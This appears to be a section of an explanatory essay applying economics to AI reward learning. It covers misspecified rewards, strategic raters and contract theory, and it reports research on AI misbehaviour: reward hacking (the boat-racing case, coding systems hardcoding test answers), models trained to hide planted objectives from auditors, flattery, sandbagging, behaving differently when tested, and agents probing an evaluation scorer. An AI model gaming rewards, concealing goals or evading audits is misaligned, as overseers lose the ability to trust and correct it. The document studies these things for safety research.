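Comparisons can be more useful when raters make mistakes. Suppose raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. If C's reward is set to 0, the logistic formula gives B a reward of 2 and A a reward of 3. A system choosing between B for certain and an even chance of A or C should choose B, because the gamble's expected reward is only 1.5. Raters who never made mistakes would reveal only that A is better than B and B is better than C. Rewards of 3 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C would also fit those preferences, but would make the gamble the better choice. The rewards inferred from the percentages are correct only if raters' mistakes follow the logistic formula.

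Using a learned reward in a new environment is riskier. Suppose researchers infer a driver's reward from the roads she chooses. One road gets her to work early half the time and late half the time. She may value both results at 10, or she may value early at 20 and late at 0. The road is worth 10 on average in either case, so her choices are the same. If roadworks end and the road now gets her there early 90% of the time, it is worth 10 under the first explanation and 18 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward inferred this way may imply almost any value for an action once the probabilities of its results change.

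Comparisons of complete trips would avoid this ambiguity, because a rater would judge early and late arrivals separately. But they would still give no information about events that could not happen in the training environment. Skalse and colleagues suggest learning from several environments, since most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar gaps.

### A slightly wrong model of the human

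Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot reveal both what people want and how they choose, so researchers have to assume a model of how people choose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, asked how much error a slightly wrong model causes in the inferred reward. They measured the distance between the inferred and true rewards on a scale from 0, where both rewards rank every way of behaving in the same order, to 1, where they are opposites.

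*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares three common models of how people choose actions. One assumes that people always choose the best action, and it tolerates no errors of any kind in its assumptions. The other two allow for people making mistakes, and they tolerate some errors in their assumptions. But if the assumed discount factor or the assumed way states evolve is even slightly wrong, none of the three can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one. At that distance, the two rewards are nearly unrelated.

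The earlier example of a firm entering a market shows how a tiny error in the discount factor can do so much damage. One change in payoffs made entry cost 9 more and each later period of staying pay 1 more. For a firm that stays for good, these changes cancel at a discount factor of 0.9, but at 0.89 they leave the firm 0.9 worse off. A change a hundred times as large also cancels at 0.9, but at 0.89 it leaves the firm 91 worse off. A learner who assumes 0.9 considers all these payoffs equivalent and could settle on any of them.

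This is a worst case, because a learner that preferred small rewards would avoid the most extreme candidates. Raters who compare single chatbot answers also don't trade off the present against the future in this way, so the discount result matters most for systems that learn from people's behaviour over time. Skalse and Abate recommend carefully testing the rewards such systems learn and combining behaviour with other sources of data.

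### Raters who want to influence the system

Suppose five raters compare chatbot answers that differ only in whether they hedge. The developer estimates how much weight each rater gives to hedging, averages the weights, and trains the chatbot to hedge if the average is positive. Four raters have a weight of −1 and the fifth has a weight of 1, so the average is −0.6 and the chatbot doesn't hedge.

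The fifth rater can change this result by exaggerating her preference. With her true weight of 1, she would choose the hedged answer 73% of the time. If she chooses it almost every time, the logistic formula gives her a weight of 6 or more. A weight of 6 raises the average to 0.4, so the chatbot hedges. The formula estimates the strength of her preference from how consistently she chooses, so no single choice looks dishonest.

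Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied methods that combine several raters' preferences. They showed that, in the worst case, one strategic rater can make the trained system almost arbitrarily bad for the group. A method is strategyproof if misreporting never benefits a rater, whatever the others report. With *k* raters, any strategyproof method will in some cases achieve at most 1/*k* of the best possible total value, or a fifth with five raters. Their proof uses a voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow the same rater or always choose between the same two options.

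Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof and uses the median of the raters' weights. In the example, the median is −1 whatever the fifth rater reports. But if her true weight were 6, hedging would be better for the group as a whole, and the median would still be −1. They prove that their method approaches the best result as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow, but only under further restrictions, including that the system can vary each feature of its behaviour independently.

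Paid raters may care more about finishing quickly than about how the chatbot turns out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions inattentive and ideologically motivated raters, and points to payment schemes that reward honest answers even when nobody can check them. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proposes auditing a share of the work and paying bonuses to give raters a reason to check an AI system's output. In its main model, a rater's effort equals the audit rate multiplied by the bonus, so auditing a fifth of the work with a bonus of 2 produces an effort of 0.4. Simulated raters who responded only a quarter to three-quarters as strongly as the model assumed still made some effort, but the simulations don't show how strongly real raters would respond.

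### A written reward is a stated incentive

In an experiment reported in 2016, OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points. The system learned to circle a group of targets and never finish the race. Points were the stated incentive, but the designers had wanted the system to finish the race.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such gaps are routine, as they are in contracts. An agreement to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars leaves out what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop, or if the peas are rotten. They list several parallel reasons for these omissions:

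| Why contracts are incomplete | Why rewards are incomplete |
|---|---|
| Nobody can foresee every situation | Designers overlook side effects |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Engineering and design are costly |
| Courts cannot verify some facts | Designers don't know how to make a system learn some goals |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward |
| A third party will settle disputes | A third party will fill in the gaps |

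When a human contract has a gap, law and custom help to fill it. A court would probably not make the buyer pay for rotten peas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that can use shared norms to fill gaps in their rewards, as people do with contracts.

They also point out that a human employee has aims of their own before signing a contract, whereas a designer chooses an AI system's reward, so in principle the designer and the system share a goal. But when the written reward departs from what the designer wants, a system that pursues that reward has a conflict of interest with the designer.

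The comparison is also limited because a trained system may not pursue its written reward at all. Employees who work for a bonus know about it and want the money. Training is more like the firm that dismissed its weakest salespeople, because it favours behaviour that scored well, whatever produced that behaviour. Suppose a developer trains a coding system on 1,000 tasks and rewards it for passing tests. On 990 tasks, the system can pass only by solving the problem, but on the other ten it could also pass by writing the expected answers into the program. A system that aims to solve problems and one that aims to pass tests would behave identically on the 990 tasks, and perhaps on all 1,000. The developer could not tell from the reward alone which system training had produced.

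*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies contract theory to groups of AI systems in which a supervising language model gives tasks to others. The supervisor doesn't see everything the others have read, and usually sees little of their reasoning. Economists call the problem adverse selection when a worker has hidden characteristics, and moral hazard when a worker takes hidden actions. The paper recommends better screening for adverse selection, and closer monitoring or outcome-based feedback for moral hazard.

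Screening and monitoring seem easier to transfer to AI than bonuses, since a bonus works only if the system values what it offers. Rauba and colleagues also cite experiments in which language models deceived people or other systems, and take them as evidence that models can acquire goals of their own. This infers payoffs from behaviour, which usually leaves other explanations open. For example, a model that was imitating scheming characters from its training text might behave the same way.

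### Audits for planted objectives

Experimental economists test their methods by assigning values to bidders and checking whether the methods recover them. AI researchers can similarly train a model to have a hidden objective and ask auditors to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was scored and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not.

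Human teams cannot repeat such an exercise once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) automated the auditor and created 56 models for it to investigate. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, including constant flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to reveal it using one of two methods, which gave four models for each behaviour.

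The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses, and an audit succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools. The table shows some of the success rates:

| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
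| Chat, plus reports from an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words another model had written | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many messages the model wrote in the role of the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many continuations of ordinary text | 58.0% |

More information did not always help. The reports from the testing tool helped the auditor notice models that deferred to users who were wrong, which it found in 41 of 64 audits instead of 17. But it found models with a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 audits, compared with 60 using chat alone. The auditor relied too much on the reports and explored less for itself.

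The auditor's success depended as much on how the researchers had planted and concealed a behaviour as on the tools. Across all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents. It succeeded in only 22.2% of audits of the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had undergone the stronger concealment training. Tools that read or adjusted a model's internal activity helped on the easiest models but reduced success where concealment training was stronger. An auditing method that works on one kind of model may fail on another, so developers should test it on several kinds.

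These rates are weak evidence of how often audits of real systems would succeed. Allowing ten guesses makes success easier, and researchers planted each behaviour through narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than ordinary training. But a stronger auditor might do better than Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model.

An auditor can also pass these audits without inferring payoffs. In one planted behaviour, for example, the model steers conversations towards an emotional bond because it secretly wants users to become attached to it. The auditor can succeed by noticing the steering. A model that merely copied such conversations would steer the same way, so a correct guess does not establish that the model wants attachment.

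### What models say and what they do

Asking a model directly is the easiest way to find out what it is pursuing, but training can make its answers less reliable without changing its behaviour much. Sheshadri and colleagues found that before concealment training, their models often admitted to the planted behaviour when asked. Afterwards they admitted to it far less often, though the behaviour remained largely intact.

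A model's admission can be unreliable too. When the researchers adjusted models' internal activity to make them more honest, the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time following these up. An answer that a developer has trained a model to give about itself reveals little, as does a wrestler's denial of rigging.

Economists often trust people's choices more than their statements because choosing means giving something up. That reason is weaker for a language model. If researchers ask a model which of two tasks it prefers and then let it pick one, both responses are text produced by the same training. If the responses differed, at least one would be a poor guide to what the model does elsewhere. If they matched, that would be weak evidence of a preference unless they still matched when the researchers changed the wording, the order of the options and what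 the model gave up by choosing.

Economic games played by models have a similar weakness. In experiments published in 2025, Elif Akata, Eric Schulz and colleagues had language models play repeated games for points. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4, released in 2023, never cooperated again after the other player defected once. It also did badly in a game where players with different favourite outcomes do best by taking turns, but it coordinated better when the researchers asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing.

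Asking for a prediction did not change the points on offer, so the earlier failures to coordinate probably came from poor reasoning about the other player rather than a dislike of taking turns. GPT-4's incentives in the prisoner's dilemma are harder to infer. Vernon Smith's method gives experimenters control over payoffs because people want the money, but nobody knows whether a model values points in a prompt. GPT-4 may have pursued the points, or it may have followed a pattern of retaliation from its training text.

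Investigators sometimes have to infer motives after the event. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, inferred in its *Brief independent investigation* of August 2026 that OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how their evaluation's scorer worked, not by stealing answer keys. Investigators could test an inference like this by rerunning the agents with a full explanation of the scorer. The agents should then lose interest if they only wanted to understand the scorer, but not if they wanted the answers.

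### Experiments that economists cannot run

AI researchers can put a model in the same situation as often as they like and change one detail to see what happens, whereas economists can rarely rerun an airline's decisions with a rival removed. Researchers can also start each run from the same point, so that earlier runs don't affect later ones. And they can inspect the model's internal activity, which nobody can do with an airline.

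These advantages are useful only if researchers know what to vary. In *AuditBench*, some models gave purely positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. An auditor using ordinary chat rarely found this, because nothing prompted it to claim to work for Anthropic. When the auditor could have the model write the user's messages, many of the imaginary users said they worked there. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Thousands of conversations that never varied the user's employer would not have revealed it.

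The same problem arises if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it behaves well in all of 10,000 test conversations. If these are a fair sample of how people use it, we can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 conversations. But if the model can tell that it is being tested, the figure applies only to tests, and its good behaviour may resemble cooperation between selfish players who fear retaliation.

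In a 2025 experiment cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, Jordan Taylor and colleagues asked auditors to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Auditors who could observe only the models' responses could not identify them. To detect this kind of behaviour, outside auditors probably need access to a model's internals or training data, although the *AuditBench* results suggest that access alone may not be enough.
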